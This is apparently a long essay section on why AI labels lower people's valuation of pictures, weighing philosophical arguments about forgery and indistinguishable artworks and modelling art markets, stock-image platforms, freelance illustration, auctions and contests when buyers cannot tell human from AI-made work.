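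People may also value a picture as an expression of someone's feelings or ideas. This fits the finding that an AI label affects judgments of profundity more than judgments of beauty. But Wang's short descriptions removed most of the label's effect on liking without attributing an intention to anyone, so some viewers may only need help finding a meaning. To test this directly, researchers could describe the same image, made in the same number of hours, as either an artist's response to a death or a trial of new software. If intention matters, people should value the picture more with the first description, even when both versions carry an AI label.

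Some people may object to the very idea of a creative machine. *Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments with 1,708 people in which AI-labelled work seemed less creative and inspired less awe. In the third, according to PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable*, the effect appeared only among people who strongly believed that creativity is uniquely human. People with this belief may differ in other ways, so researchers would need to change the belief, perhaps with a persuasive article about animal or machine creativity, and see whether the label effect changes too. If effort or intention fully explained the label effect, changing the belief shouldn't alter it.

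Many artists object that companies trained generators on their work without permission, and some people may value AI pictures less for that reason. This concern is probably a more recent influence, because Horton's first two experiments found the label effect in 2017 and 2018, before most people had heard of the dispute. The concern may have strengthened the effect since. Researchers could test this by telling some buyers that every artist in the training set had agreed and received payment. *Generative AI and Artists* (2024) uses choices between products to study how compensation for artists affects willingness to pay. It also found that people would pay *more* for products with an AI image when the prompt included an artist's name, so imitation alone doesn't deter buyers.

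Finally, buyers may expect AI pictures to be plentiful. A generator can make a thousand variations overnight, which should reduce a picture's resale value but not its beauty. This would fit with the label affecting price more than liking, and with Gu and Li's experts losing more interest in collecting than in buying. In Horton's third experiment, however, the gallery details described each work as a single oil painting on canvas, and the AI label still lowered its estimated value. People may have assumed that the machine could paint another. An experiment could offer the same AI-labelled image either as one signed print, with the file deleted afterwards, or as an unlimited edition. If expected plenty explains the discount, the single print should sell for nearly as much as a human-labelled one, and people should like the image equally in both versions.

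## Can an invisible difference be a difference in quality?

An AI label can lower people's opinion of a picture without changing anything in it. Experiments can measure the drop, but they can't settle whether the viewers are mistaken. Philosophers were already debating this question in the 1960s, mostly about forged paintings, and their arguments only partly apply to AI-made pictures.

Suppose a painter spends three weeks at a drawing tablet on a picture of a flooded meadow at dusk. Someone else, who has never seen that picture, types a one-sentence description of a flooded meadow into an image generator and keeps the fourth result. Both print their pictures at the same size on the same paper, and nobody can tell the prints apart. In a mild version, the two files differ in small ways that no viewer has noticed yet. In an extreme version, they match pixel for pixel, which would practically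 never happen but removes every visible difference.

### The charge of snobbery

The argument that the painted meadow can't be better goes roughly like this:

1. How good a picture is depends only on what people can see in it.
2. Learning who made a picture changes nothing that people can see in it.
3. So learning who made it is no reason to think it better or worse, and people who change their verdict are responding to something else, such as prestige or prejudice.

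Some people would pay a fortune for an original drawing but don't want a reproduction they couldn't tell from it. In 1965 the writer Arthur Koestler took the position, as Dutton describes it in *Artistic Crimes* (1979), that such people are confused at best and snobs at worst.

Alexander similarly observes in Astral Codex Ten that people call AI art hideous slop, yet many can't tell it from the work of great artists without labels. He thinks it is very human to revere prestigious people and to sneer at anything that seems new, low-status or too easy to get, "without either impulse connecting with the actual content of the painting".

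He also concedes that people who complain about slop may be objecting to the house style he left out, and that some artists may notice small incongruities that others miss. Those artists can see the difference, so the argument doesn't apply to them. Ilzo compared AI art to dinner parties where the hosts keep serving protein shakes with far too much sweetener, and a guest who can taste the sweetener isn't a snob for disliking it.

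Alexander's last example is a problem for the first premise. He mentions the urinal that Marcel Duchamp tried to exhibit as art. In a 2004 survey, art professionals judged it the most influential artwork of the twentieth century, and few of them can have chosen it for how it looked. If the urinal is a great artwork, an artwork's quality doesn't depend only on what people can see.

*Aesthetics, Experience & Discrimination* divides the sceptic's position into two more careful claims: a feature is aesthetic only if it affects people's experience of the work, and it affects their experience only if they can tell things that have it from things that don't. Ground-breaking originality is an obvious problem for this view, because it seems to matter in art but nobody can detect it just by looking.

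### Differences that people could learn to see

Goodman, in *Arte y autenticidad*, a Spanish translation of his 1968 discussion of forgery, imagines Rembrandt's *Lucretia* hanging beside a superb copy. He knows from laboratory tests which is which, but if someone swapped them while he slept, he couldn't tell. He argues that they can differ aesthetically all the same:

1. What people can see depends on practice. Twins who look identical to strangers look different to their family.
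2. Someone who knows that two pictures have different origins has evidence of a difference they might learn to see, and a reason to look at the two differently now.
3. Facts that determine how people should look at a picture are among its aesthetic properties.
4. So a difference in origin can be an aesthetic difference before anyone can see it.

Goodman's best evidence is the career of Han van Meegeren, a Dutch painter who forged more than a dozen works by Vermeer and other seventeenth-century artists. In 1937, a leading authority called one of them Vermeer's masterpiece. Van Meegeren confessed only after the war, when he stood trial for selling a national treasure to the enemy, because one of his fakes had reached Hermann Göring's collection. Some critics refused to believe him. A few decades later, even amateurs wondered how anyone could have been fooled.

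According to Goodman, each fake that experts accepted joined the "Vermeers" with which they compared the next one, so the next one looked more plausible. He thinks the differences became obvious after the confession because people could then compare a group of real Vermeers with a group of van Meegerens, not because their eyes had improved.

This argument works fairly well for the mild version of the two meadows. A viewer who knows that one is AI-made might check whether the reflections match the reeds, and training helps people find such errors, at least in photographs. But the viewer might discover that the painter got the reflections wrong and the generator got them right. Goodman says that an original needn't be better than a copy, and that he has shown only that two pictures can differ.

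The comparison with van Meegeren also has a weakness, because his fakes came from one person with lasting habits, such as the heavy-lidded eyes he gave his figures, while AI-made pictures come from many changing generators. What viewers learn from one generator may soon be out of date.

In the extreme version, there is no difference that viewers could learn to see. Goodman doubts that anyone could prove this about two paintings, since an instrument would have to compare their colours in every light and from every angle. For digital pictures, though, a computer can compare the files almost instantly. Goodman also argues that even with a proof, people would be relying on it and not on their eyes to decide whether the pictures differ aesthetically. This seems too quick, because the sceptic claims only that a difference nobody can see isn't aesthetic, and can accept that there are other ways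 than looking to find out what people can see.

Irvin (2007), in *Forgery and the Corruption of Aesthetic Understanding*, builds on Goodman to defend some of what looks like snobbery. People get better at looking at art partly by trusting artists and experts who they suspect see more than they do. So a beginner who finds a Vermeer dull has a reason to keep looking, and may come to see what others admire. On this view, deferring to prestige can be a sensible way to learn, which Alexander's account leaves out. The painter's earlier work might give viewers the same reason to keep looking at the meadow, and so might the prompter's, if they had a record of choosing well.

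### The category a picture belongs to

Kendall Walton's 1970 article "Categories of Art" contains a reply that could apply even to the extreme version. Walton imagines a society that has no paintings but makes reliefs called "guernicas". These have the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica*, but their surfaces are moulded like different kinds of terrain. To these people, Picasso's picture would be a perfectly flat guernica. Walton suspects that they would find it "cold, stark, lifeless", where we find it violent and dynamic (passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Modes of Expression*, 2020). They would notice the flatness, which we take for granted, and pay no attention to the colour patches.

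Walton calls a feature *standard* for a category if a work needs it to belong there, *variable* if it makes no difference to membership, and *contra-standard* if it tends to rule the work out. Flatness is standard for paintings and variable for guernicas. His argument then runs:

1. How a work strikes people depends partly on which of its features are standard, variable or contra-standard in the category in which they perceive it.
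2. Some categories are correct for a work and others are not, and the history of its making helps to decide which.
3. A work has the aesthetic properties that it seems to have when people perceive it in a correct category.
4. So two works that match in every visible detail can have different aesthetic properties.

Suppose every reed in the meadow is equally sharp, even on the far bank. Sharpness varies a lot among paintings, so someone who thinks the picture is a painting may see the uniform sharpness as the artist's choice and find it obsessive or airless. Someone used to the even detail of generated pictures may take that sharpness for granted and find the reeds merely neat.

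It is less clear that the two meadows have different correct categories. Walton's 1970 criteria for a correct category include how many of its standard features the work has, how rewarding the work is when perceived in that category, what the maker intended, and whether the maker's society recognised the category. The generated meadow looks like a landscape painting and is attractive as one, and the prompter may well have wanted people to see it that way. If so, "landscape painting" could be correct for both, and Walton's argument would show no difference between them.

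Walton revisits the article in *Aesthetic Properties* (2020), where he also doubts that seeing something as an etching differs much from seeing it as an apparent etching. The same doubt applies to seeing the meadow as painted or as apparently painted. But he still holds that the way someone made a work can affect how others should perceive it, even if they can't see how it was made.

Savčić (2025), in *Artworks or Aesthetic Objects?*, draws a stricter conclusion from Walton. The paper concerns AICAN, the name Savčić uses for the network that Elgammal and colleagues trained in 2017 to avoid established styles. Savčić argues that its pictures belong to no established category and lack both an artist's intention and a history of production. On this view, nothing determines how people should perceive the pictures, so no judgment of their aesthetic properties is simply correct. Savčić would call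 them aesthetic objects rather than artworks, placing them in a class that includes natural things people enjoy looking at.

Among the opponents Savčić quotes, Marian Mazzone and Ahmed Elgammal argue that AICAN's pictures should count as art, and Alice Helliwell finds it hard to see why a urinal can be art if a generated picture can't. Savčić replies that Duchamp's urinal was significant because it lacked aesthetic appeal, whereas AI-made pictures attract attention because they have it. But most paintings also attract people by their looks, so this difference in purpose can't be what keeps generated pictures from being artworks.

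The claim that AICAN's pictures have no history of production is also debatable, since researchers chose its training paintings and decided to reward unfamiliar styles. Savčić limits the argument to AICAN pictures that no artist has modified. The argument is weaker when applied to the generated meadow, because a person asked for a familiar kind of picture, rejected three versions and kept one.

### Originality and achievement

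In 1965, Alfred Lessing agreed with the sceptic about looks. As Irvin explains, he held that aesthetic value doesn't depend on whether a work is a forgery. But he thought originality depends on when a work was made, because originality is what an artist's or school's work as a whole adds to art in its time. A picture in Vermeer's style added something new in the seventeenth century but not in the twentieth. Lessing concluded that a forgery can lack originality, and so be artistically worse, without looking worse.

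Lessing's argument gives little reason to rate the painted meadow above the generated one. If both pictures resemble the work of Charles-François Daubigny, whose river scene of 1863 was in Alexander's test, the argument distinguishes them from Daubigny's work but not from each other, because a painter working in that manner today comes to it as late as the generator does. It would support rating the painted meadow higher if the painter had invented the style and the generator had learned it from the painter's other pictures. Irvin adds that artists such as Komar and Melamid have used old styles to comment on art and its history, so an out-of-date style isn't a fault in itself.

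Dutton rejects the idea that looks can be judged on their own in the first place:

1. A work of art is the result of a performance, in which someone does something within certain limits.
2. To judge a performance, people need to know what the performer did and what the limits were.
3. Works that look or sound the same can result from different performances.
4. So they can differ in achievement, which is part of their value as art.

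In Dutton's example, a listener named Smith is thrilled by the speed of a recording of Liszt's *Transcendental Études*, until a friend explains that the pianist played at practice tempo and engineers sped up the tape. Dutton argues that Smith's disappointment is reasonable because he had admired the speed as something a person did with ten fingers. Painters also work within limits. Fifteenth-century Italian artists had to give the Virgin a red robe and a blue cloak, which are hard to harmonise. Perugino let a striped green shawl dominate the picture, while Filippino Lippi covered the robe with the cloak. A viewer who doesn't know the rule can enjoy the colours but won't see how the painter solved the problem.

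On this account, the painted meadow may well be the greater achievement, because the painter had to work out how to keep the water bright under a darkening sky and the prompter didn't. But a harder task doesn't automatically produce a better picture, and the painter's three weeks matter only if they were used to do something worth doing. Irvin imagines a painter with failing sight who works through a small magnifying glass and has to remember the details outside it. If the style of one part doesn't match the rest, the painter's eyesight explains the flaw but doesn't remove it.

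### Works that look exactly alike

*The Artworld* (Danto, 1964) describes two painters who decorate opposite walls of a science library. Each paints a white panel with a black horizontal line across the middle. In *Newton's First Law*, the line is the path of a particle on which no force acts, so it runs straight across and continues beyond the edges. In *Newton's Third Law*, the line is where a mass pressing down meets a mass pressing up, so the picture contains two bodies and no path. A blunt visitor, Testadura, protests that he sees only black and white paint, and Danto agrees that he has overlooked nothing.

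Danto's other example is Andy Warhol's copies of Brillo soap-pad cartons. He assumes that two things can look the same even if they are different artworks or only one of them is art, and that neither looks nor craft can explain the difference. The Brillo company could have made its boxes from plywood, as Warhol did, without producing art. Danto concludes that the difference must come from something the eye can't pick out, "an atmosphere of artistic theory, a knowledge of the history of art".

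Danto's argument can favor either meadow picture. If the painter's family lost its farm in that flood, the painted meadow may be about the loss, while the generated one may not be about anything in particular. But the prompter could exhibit the generated one as a work about how software depicts a meadow after training on millions of images. It would then be a different work from the painting, and perhaps a more interesting one.

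The argument is also about what makes something art, and Danto says a Brillo box may be art without being good. Moving from a difference in meaning to a difference in quality requires another premise, that the ideas a picture expresses can make it better or worse. Irvin accepts this premise, and it seems right, but a strict formalist, who thinks only visible properties matter, would reject it.

### Where the comparison with forgery fails

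Dutton objects to forgeries because they misrepresent an achievement. A picture labeled as AI-made misrepresents nothing, so if anything is wrong with it, the fault must be different from that of a van Meegeren forgery. The label also puts the picture in the right comparison group from the start, which avoids the confusion Goodman described.

A prompter who claims to have painted the meadow deceives viewers, even without borrowing another artist's name. Dutton describes a similar case, in which a musician promises an improvisation and then plays a piece composed in advance. The music is the musician's own, but the audience wrongly believes the musician made it up while playing.

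If the work is honestly labelled, its merit depends on how much the prompter achieved. Dutton leaves room for new kinds of achievement. If electronic speeding-up became normal, he writes, listeners would praise the engineers for it, and he wouldn't object. He thinks an engineer's achievement differs in kind from a pianist's but isn't necessarily inferior. But he also quotes Walton's remark that an all-powerful God's creation of the Grand Canyon is hardly an achievement, and that the sped-up recording is similar because "the result is too easy to be impressive".

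Prompting may be too easy in some cases and not in others. To find out, other people could prompt the same generator for a flooded meadow at dusk. If most of them get an equally good picture within four tries, the original prompter contributed little beyond the idea, and most of the credit belongs to the engineers and to the artists whose work the generator learned from. If they usually get something much worse, the original prompter either did something they didn't or was lucky. Repeating the test with pictures of other subjects would help separate skill from luck.

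Two people supplied most of the AI-made pictures in Alexander's test, which suggests that some prompters are better than others, though these two may just have submitted more pictures. Someone who makes two hundred versions, rejects nearly all of them for reasons they can explain, and repaints the water by hand has done much more than the prompter in the example, but an "AI-made" label covers the work of both.

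### What an unlabelled test can measure

A picture's visual appeal is how good it looks, its artistic achievement is what someone accomplished by making it, and its market price is what buyers pay for it. Two things can be similar in one of these respects but very different in another. Danto notes that Warhol's boxes cost about two thousand times as much as the ordinary cartons they resembled, and he sets the price aside when he asks what makes them art.

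An unlabelled test can measure visual appeal, but if Walton is right, viewers who aren't given a label will assume a category and perceive the picture in it. A blind rating of the generated meadow may therefore show how good it looks to people who take it for a painting.

The same test measures artistic achievement no better than it measures originality. Viewers may notice skilful handling of light, but they can't know whether it came from the person who made the picture or from the thousands of painters whose work the generator learned from. To judge achievement, they would need more information than a label gives, such as sketches, prompts and rejected versions.

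An unlabelled auction could show what people would pay for a picture based on its looks and their assumptions about its origin, but not what they would pay once they knew who made it.

So a viewer who likes the generated meadow, then thinks less of it after learning its source, isn't necessarily being inconsistent. If they now say that the colours are ugly, prejudice is a likely explanation, unless the label has changed what kind of picture they take it to be. If they say that it is less of an achievement than they had thought, they may be right. In label experiments, liking fell less than estimates of worth and profundity. This is roughly what one would expect if many people distinguish between how a picture looks and what it achieves, though it doesn't rule out prejudice. Viewers who mark down a picture made from a one-line prompt as much as one carefully reworked for sixty hours are probably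 not judging achievement.

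## What happens in art markets when buyers cannot tell?

When buyers want human-made art but can't recognise it, human-made art sells for less, because buyers allow for the chance that any picture is AI-made. The economist George Akerlof described this kind of problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), with used cars as the example. The seller knows whether a car is sound and the buyer doesn't, so the buyer offers what an average car is worth. Some owners of good cars keep them because the offer is too low. The average car on sale is then worse, so buyers offer even less.

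Suppose a buyer values a picture at 100 if a person made it and 40 if AI did, and half of the pictures on sale are AI-made. A buyer who can't tell at all should pay up to:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(100) + \tfrac{1}{2}(40) = 70$$

Compared with a market where everyone knows the source, a human artist loses 30 on each sale and an AI seller gains 30.

Now let buyers judge by eye, with the error rates from the AI Art Turing Test (37% false positives and 42% false negatives). Of 100 human-made and 100 AI-made pictures, they will call 63 of the human-made ones and 42 of the AI-made ones "human". So 60% of the pictures they call human really are, and such a picture is worth 76 to them. Of the pictures they call AI-made, 39% are human-made, so those are worth about 63. On average, a human-made picture earns:

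$$0.63(76) + 0.37(63.4) \approx 71$$

The same calculation with the expert artists' error rates from the study by Ha and colleagues (21% and 15%) gives about 82.

| Buyers' ability | Price if judged human | Price if judged AI | Average for human-made | Average for AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Ordinary viewers | 76 | 63 | 71 | 69 |
| Expert artists | 90 | 52 | 82 | 58 |
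| Perfect | 100 | 40 | 100 | 40 |

Ordinary viewers' skill is worth surprisingly little to the artist. If *a* is the share of human-made pictures that buyers call human, and *b* is the share of AI-made pictures that they call human, the fraction of the 60-point price gap that their judgment restores is:

$$\frac{(a-b)^2}{(a+b)(2-a-b)}$$

The denominator is close to 1 in both cases, so the fraction is roughly (a − b)². That is 0.21², or 4%, for ordinary viewers and 0.64², or 41%, for experts. The difference is squared because viewers who struggle to tell AI art from human art make more mistakes and also have good reason not to pay much more for a picture they believe is human-made.

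These figures assume that buyers know how common AI-made pictures are and how often they misjudge them, that they don't mind risk, and that they compete until the price equals the expected value. They also assume that one buyer's verdict sets the price of each picture. Overconfident buyers would pay too much for AI-made pictures they mistook for human-made ones, and too little for human-made pictures they suspected were AI-made. The values of 100 and 40 are invented, and the gap between them is probably too wide for many buyers, since an AI label lowered estimated value by about a quarter in one of Horton's experiments. With values of 100 and 75, the price without information would be 87.5.

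Now suppose that artists can leave the market. Each has a minimum price, these minimums are spread evenly between 50 and 90, and the supply of AI-made pictures doesn't change. At a price of 70, half of the artists stop selling. Human-made pictures are now a third of the market, so the price falls to 60, and only a quarter of the original artists remain. The price then falls to 52, and after another round no artists are left. Buyers can get only AI-made pictures, at 40, although they would have paid 100 for human-made ones and every artist would have accepted 90.

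If buyers make errors as often as ordinary viewers, the market still collapses, but more slowly. If they make errors as often as the experts, it settles with about 74% of the artists still selling, at an average price of about 80. A moderate improvement in buyers' information could therefore prevent a collapse, although the exact improvement needed depends on invented costs.

The outcome is different if buyers care only about looks. Two pictures that look equally good are worth the same to them, and not knowing the source does buyers no harm. But artists can still lose. If someone with a generator can profit from selling a picture at 5, competition will push prices towards 5, and an artist who needs 50 won't get the work.

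An artist's loss comes from confusion about the source if a perfect label would help, and from substitution if buyers would read the label and choose the cheap image anyway.

### Stock images

The best evidence on whether buyers substitute AI images for human ones comes from a market where they could see which were which. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied one of the largest platforms for stock images, ready-made pictures that businesses and journalists license for websites and articles. Buyers pay a monthly subscription for a set number of images, all images cost the same, and the artist receives 33% of the net price.

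In December 2022, the platform announced that it would accept AI-generated images, and the policy took effect six months later. Sellers had to label any image made wholly or partly with AI. Software and human reviewers checked submissions, and a seller who lied could lose the account and every image in it.

For legal reasons, the platform continued to ban AI-generated images that showed real brands, which gave the researchers a comparison group. They collected about 3.3 million images under 1,841 search keywords, including 395 keywords mainly about brands, such as Starbucks or Chanel. They compared how the brand keywords and the other keywords changed after the announcement, a method called difference-in-differences. A general fall in subscriptions, for example, should affect both groups and cancel out. The comparison would be less reliable if buyers switched from branded images to AI-generated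 ones, but a second method designed to reduce this problem gave broadly similar results.

Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, gives newer estimates from the same marketplace:

| | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |

The estimated rise in total sales was only 39% in the 2025 version, so the estimate evidently depends on choices in the analysis. The losses for human-made images were similar in both versions.

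The platform labelled AI images and kept prices uniform, so hidden quality can't easily explain these losses. Many buyers licensed images they saw were labelled as AI, which suggests they didn't strongly prefer human work. Someone who needs a picture of a woman filling up a car for an article about petrol prices probably doesn't care much who made it.

This market also differs from Akerlof's market for lemons, in which the sellers of the best goods leave first. Here, the estimated quality of new images made without AI rose by 2%, which suggests that weaker artists left. "The good ones stay and the bad ones leave," Goldberg says in Waikar's *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win* (2025). However, the study measured quality by using a computer model to estimate how likely an image was to sell, based on earlier sales, so an unusual photograph with few buyers would count as poor.

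If the number of artists fell by 29%, their combined output by 15% and their combined sales by 28%, then each remaining artist produced about 20% more images on average but sold about as many as before. This calculation is rough because the estimates are averages across many small keyword markets, not totals for the platform.

Some artists left the platform before they faced any AI competition there. In the 2025 version, the number of artists publishing images made without AI fell by about 16% in the six months after the announcement. Those who left may have expected lower sales or objected to the policy, and a label wouldn't have kept those who objected.

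The two versions report different effects on variety. The earlier one found that AI increased it, while the later one found that AI images clustered around similar content and that artists working without AI moved into niches. If the later finding holds, human artists may still have room in subjects where buyers need something unusual. However, the earlier version found that AI production grew proportionally more in small markets than in large ones.

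### Attention, and a market without labels

Much digital art earns money indirectly, by attracting followers who later pay for a subscription or commission. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied this on Pixiv, a large Japanese site for anime and manga art. In October 2022, the company behind NovelAI launched an image generator that was very good at this style. By November, about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-made, compared with only 4% of new comics. Comics probably lagged because their characters need to look the same in every panel, and generators couldn't yet do that reliably.

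The researchers therefore compared illustrators with comic artists, leaving out those who posted AI-made work. After the launch, illustrators uploaded 10.1% fewer posts than they would have if they had followed the comic artists' trend. The drop was 14.3% among those who linked to commercial sites, for example to sell subscriptions. Illustrations also received fewer bookmarks, and uploads and bookmarks fell more for artists who drew characters from franchises with many AI-made posts. If comic artists lost attention too, these figures understate the effect.

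Pixiv flags AI-made posts using uploaders' declarations and its own detection software, so viewers could usually find out which posts were AI-made. The simplest explanation is that the new pictures took up space in search results and time that viewers would have spent on other artists. Kim, Jin and Lee suggest putting AI-made and human-made pictures on separate pages. This might help more than a label on a mixed page, because viewers wouldn't have to scroll past one kind to find the other.

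Neither platform shows what happens when AI work carries no label. The closest large study, *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026), ran detection software on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels sold on Amazon, none of which disclosed whether they contained AI text. Books with more than 25% AI text made up 20% of the sample but only 12.1% of sales, while books with no detected AI text made up 62.9% of the sample and 71.7% of sales. Even without labels, readers evidently didn't treat all the books as equally good, and they may have judged them by reviews, previews or an author's earlier novels.

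Authors who didn't use AI still earned less. In seven of eight genres, books with no AI text that came out in 2025 earned less around their launch than similar books from 2023. Falling earnings are what the lemons model predicts, but a flood of openly labelled novels could have the same effect, and the study can't separate the two. It is also observational, so other changes in the book market may have contributed. (The headline growth figures need care. The sample contains only books published since January 2023, so the catalogue was bound to grow many times over from its first quarter.)

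### Commissioned illustration

A client who asks ChatGPT for a poster knows that no illustrator made it. The client has knowingly substituted AI art for an illustrator's work, so the useful question is how many commissions illustrators have lost.

Studies of freelance websites disagree about how much image generators have reduced image-related work. *Who Is AI Replacing?* found that they reduced job posts for image creation on one leading platform by 17%. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* reported much smaller losses on Upwork, where freelancers in the more exposed occupations, such as graphic design, had about 2% fewer contracts and 5% lower monthly earnings in the first six to eight months after DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) detected little effect on image-related freelance work and suggested that the generators of the time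 weren't powerful or versatile enough.

These results are partly compatible. A drop in advertised jobs needn't produce an equal drop in completed contracts, since many posts never lead to a hire. The studies also classified image work differently. They all cover the first generators available to the public, so they are a poor guide to the size of the effect now.

The Upwork researchers also found that freelancers with the best records lost more than others in the same occupation. They suggest that AI helps weaker freelancers produce work closer to that of the best, which leaves clients less willing to pay extra for a strong reputation. Akerlof's market for lemons, in which good sellers leave because buyers cannot judge quality, fits this case less well because Upwork clients can see ratings and past work.

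*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) reports that art and illustration fell from about 1.24% to 1.10% of Upwork's job posts between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, a drop of roughly a ninth. Graphic and presentation design barely changed, at a little over 10%, while video and animation rose by 1.4 percentage points to almost 10%. These are shares of all posts, so they don't show whether the number of illustration jobs fell. The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both benefit if people believe that freelancers can prosper alongside AI.

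Artists' own accounts are much bleaker. In *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 professional visual artists, mostly in North America and Europe, between October 2025 and January 2026. They found that 80% believed they were competing with AI. When asked about income, 54% said AI had reduced theirs and 43% gave a neutral answer. The researchers checked most participants' credentials but recruited largely through the first author's contacts and online communities. Almost all participants (99%) disliked generative AI, and the researchers acknowledge that people with strong negative views may have been more likely to respond.

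Trade bodies have collected similar accounts. The Independent says that nearly a third of illustrators in a UK report had lost commissions or had projects cancelled because of generative AI. The Association of Illustrators and four other creators' organisations published that report as part of a campaign for regulation, according to Creative Boom's *Brave New World?*. In a survey by the Association of Photographers, 58% said they had lost commissioned work to AI, but only about 20% of the association's 3,000 or so members replied, according to Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work*. If none of the other members had lost work, the figure for the whole membership would be about 12%. That is surely too low, but it shows how much the result depends on who replied.

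Adobe, which sells image generators, is more optimistic. Its report *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) finds "redistribution rather than replacement", partly because US job postings for creative professionals rose over six months. But postings for employees are weak evidence about freelance illustrators, and six months is too short to establish a trend. Illustrators have probably lost a meaningful amount of routine work, but nobody has a reliable current estimate of how much.

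Clients in this market may not know the source of the work either, because hiring a person doesn't guarantee human-made work. In interviews for *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), 10 of 11 Bangladeshi freelancers in design and media said they used AI tools, and 7 said AI was replacing human work. One said AI takes at most 15 minutes to make a logo, which used to take three to five days. A client might not mind a quick logo at a low price, but a client who pays for four days of drawing has reason to complain if the freelancer spent 15 minutes prompting AI.

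In some parts of the trade, clients care a lot about whether a human made the work. Jiang and colleagues quote a concept artist who says that art directors immediately blacklist illustrators they catch using AI, and another artist who gained customers because people wanted handmade things. These buyers value human work more, so the lemons model applies, and artists who can prove how they work have an advantage.

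### Galleries and auctions

Buyers have paid high prices for art openly connected with AI. *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (Van Heerden, 2025) reports that "Augmented Intelligence", Christie's first auction devoted to AI art, raised $728,784 online between 20 February and 5 March 2025, although about 6,500 people signed an open letter asking Christie's to cancel it. They objected that some of the artists might have used AI models trained on copyrighted work without permission.

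Demand was very uneven. Refik Anadol's *Machine Hallucinations – ISS Dreams – A* sold for $277,200, above its estimate of $150,000 to $200,000, and made up 38% of the total. The next lot, by Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst, sold for $94,500. The median price of the 28 lots that sold was about $10,400. Eight of them sold for less than their low estimates, even though Christie's published prices include the buyer's fee and its estimates do not. The six unsold lots included Pindar Van Arman's *Emerging Faces*, estimated at $180,000 to $250,000.

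These buyers knew that computers had helped make the works, and they knew whose work they were buying. Christie's put each artist's name above the lot, usually with a year of birth. Many lots included a physical object, such as a tapestry or an oil painting, and Anadol and several others had already shown work at well-known institutions. In the price example, AI-made work is worth 40 regardless of the artist, but in this market the artist's reputation can easily matter more than the use of AI.

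The Christie's sale is poor evidence of how an ordinary AI-made picture would sell. Some lots had little in common with the output of a one-sentence prompt. Harold Cohen and Charles Csuri pioneered computer art long before text-to-image generators existed, and Sofia Crespo and Anna Ridler worked from photographs they had taken themselves. Christie's also didn't sell comparable works without the AI theme, so nobody can tell whether the theme raised or lowered prices. Novelty may have raised prices in a few cases, such as the portrait of Alan Turing by the humanoid robot Ai-Da that sold for about $1 million at Sotheby's in November 2024.

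Leitch and Chen (2025), in *Unlimited Editions*, argue that an artist's work is valuable as art because artists die and leave a limited number of works. A generator can keep producing pictures in a dead painter's style without adding to those works. The argument fits the market for Renoirs, which collectors buy partly because nobody can make another one. It explains less about the market for $200 prints by unknown illustrators, where most buyers don't know how many others exist.

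Failing to disclose that art is AI-made could do the most damage in that cheaper market. An auction house can afford to investigate a $200,000 painting, but nobody will spend $500 checking a $200 print. Online print shops are therefore more likely than Christie's to have Akerlof's problem, though there seem to be no good sales data comparing labelled and unlabelled AI-made prints.

### Contests

Judges in art contests have mistaken AI-generated work for human work, and human work for AI-generated work. In 2022, Jason Allen won a digital art prize at the Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture he had made with Midjourney. Allen had named Midjourney in the entry, but the judges didn't know that it was an AI image generator. They later said they would have given it the prize anyway, though artists who had painted their entries by hand may have thought that using AI affected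 the picture's merit.

The following year, Boris Eldagsen won a category of the Sony World Photography Awards with an AI-generated image that resembled an old portrait of two women. He turned down the prize, saying he had entered to find out whether competitions were prepared for AI images. The organisers said he had told them about the use of AI before they announced the winners, so it isn't clear how far they were deceived.

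In 2024, Miles Astray did the opposite and entered a real photograph in the AI category of the 1839 Awards. It showed a flamingo with its head tucked out of sight, so it looked like a pink ball on legs. The jury gave it third place and the public voted it the winner. The organisers disqualified it when Astray told them it was a photograph.

These cases show that judges can be wrong, but not how often. All three became known through what the entrants said, and an entrant who wanted to keep the prize would have kept quiet.

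Contests have one advantage over markets in that organisers need to check only the possible winners. Suppose 10% of 1,000 entries are AI-made, and these are twice as likely as the others to reach a shortlist of 20. About 18% of the shortlist, or three or four pictures, would then be AI-made. Asking 20 finalists for sketches, layered files or original camera files takes far less work than asking 1,000 entrants. With this evidence, organisers also don't have to rely on judging by eye, which would lead to many wrongful accusations.

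### Proof from the artist

Under the lemons model, one remedy is for artists to prove that their pictures are human-made. An artist who can do this can sell a picture for 100 instead of 70, so it is worth spending up to 30 on proof. *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI* (Makridis, 2026) argues more generally that reliable records of origin become economically important if audiences value human-made work.

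Many artists already keep such records. One artist in the survey by Jiang and colleagues had seen others face false accusations and now records the making of most works. These records are much better evidence than a judgment by eye, because a forger has to invent a whole history consistent with the finished picture. But Paints-Undo, a program released in 2024, can generate a video of plausible drawing steps from a finished picture. A live drawing session or a dated series of messages with a client is harder to fake than a video.

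Proof also lowers the price of work by artists who don't have it. Suppose that half of the human artists in the example document their work and sell it for 100. The remaining pictures are now two thirds AI-made, so their price falls from 70 to 60. A painter who never filmed anything, or who wants to sell drawings from ten years ago, earns less because other artists documented their work. As proof becomes more common, buyers have more reason to suspect that pictures without it are AI-made.

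Technical records could make it easier to prove how a picture was made. Content Credentials, a standard supported by Adobe, Microsoft and many camera makers, attaches a cryptographically signed history to a file. It can record which camera or program made the picture and how it was edited, and software can detect later tampering with the record. But a screenshot doesn't keep the record, and many websites remove it from uploaded pictures. A valid signature also guarantees only what the device or program recorded. If someone photographs an AI-made print with a trusted camera, the record will correctly identify the file as a photograph but won't show that AI made the print.

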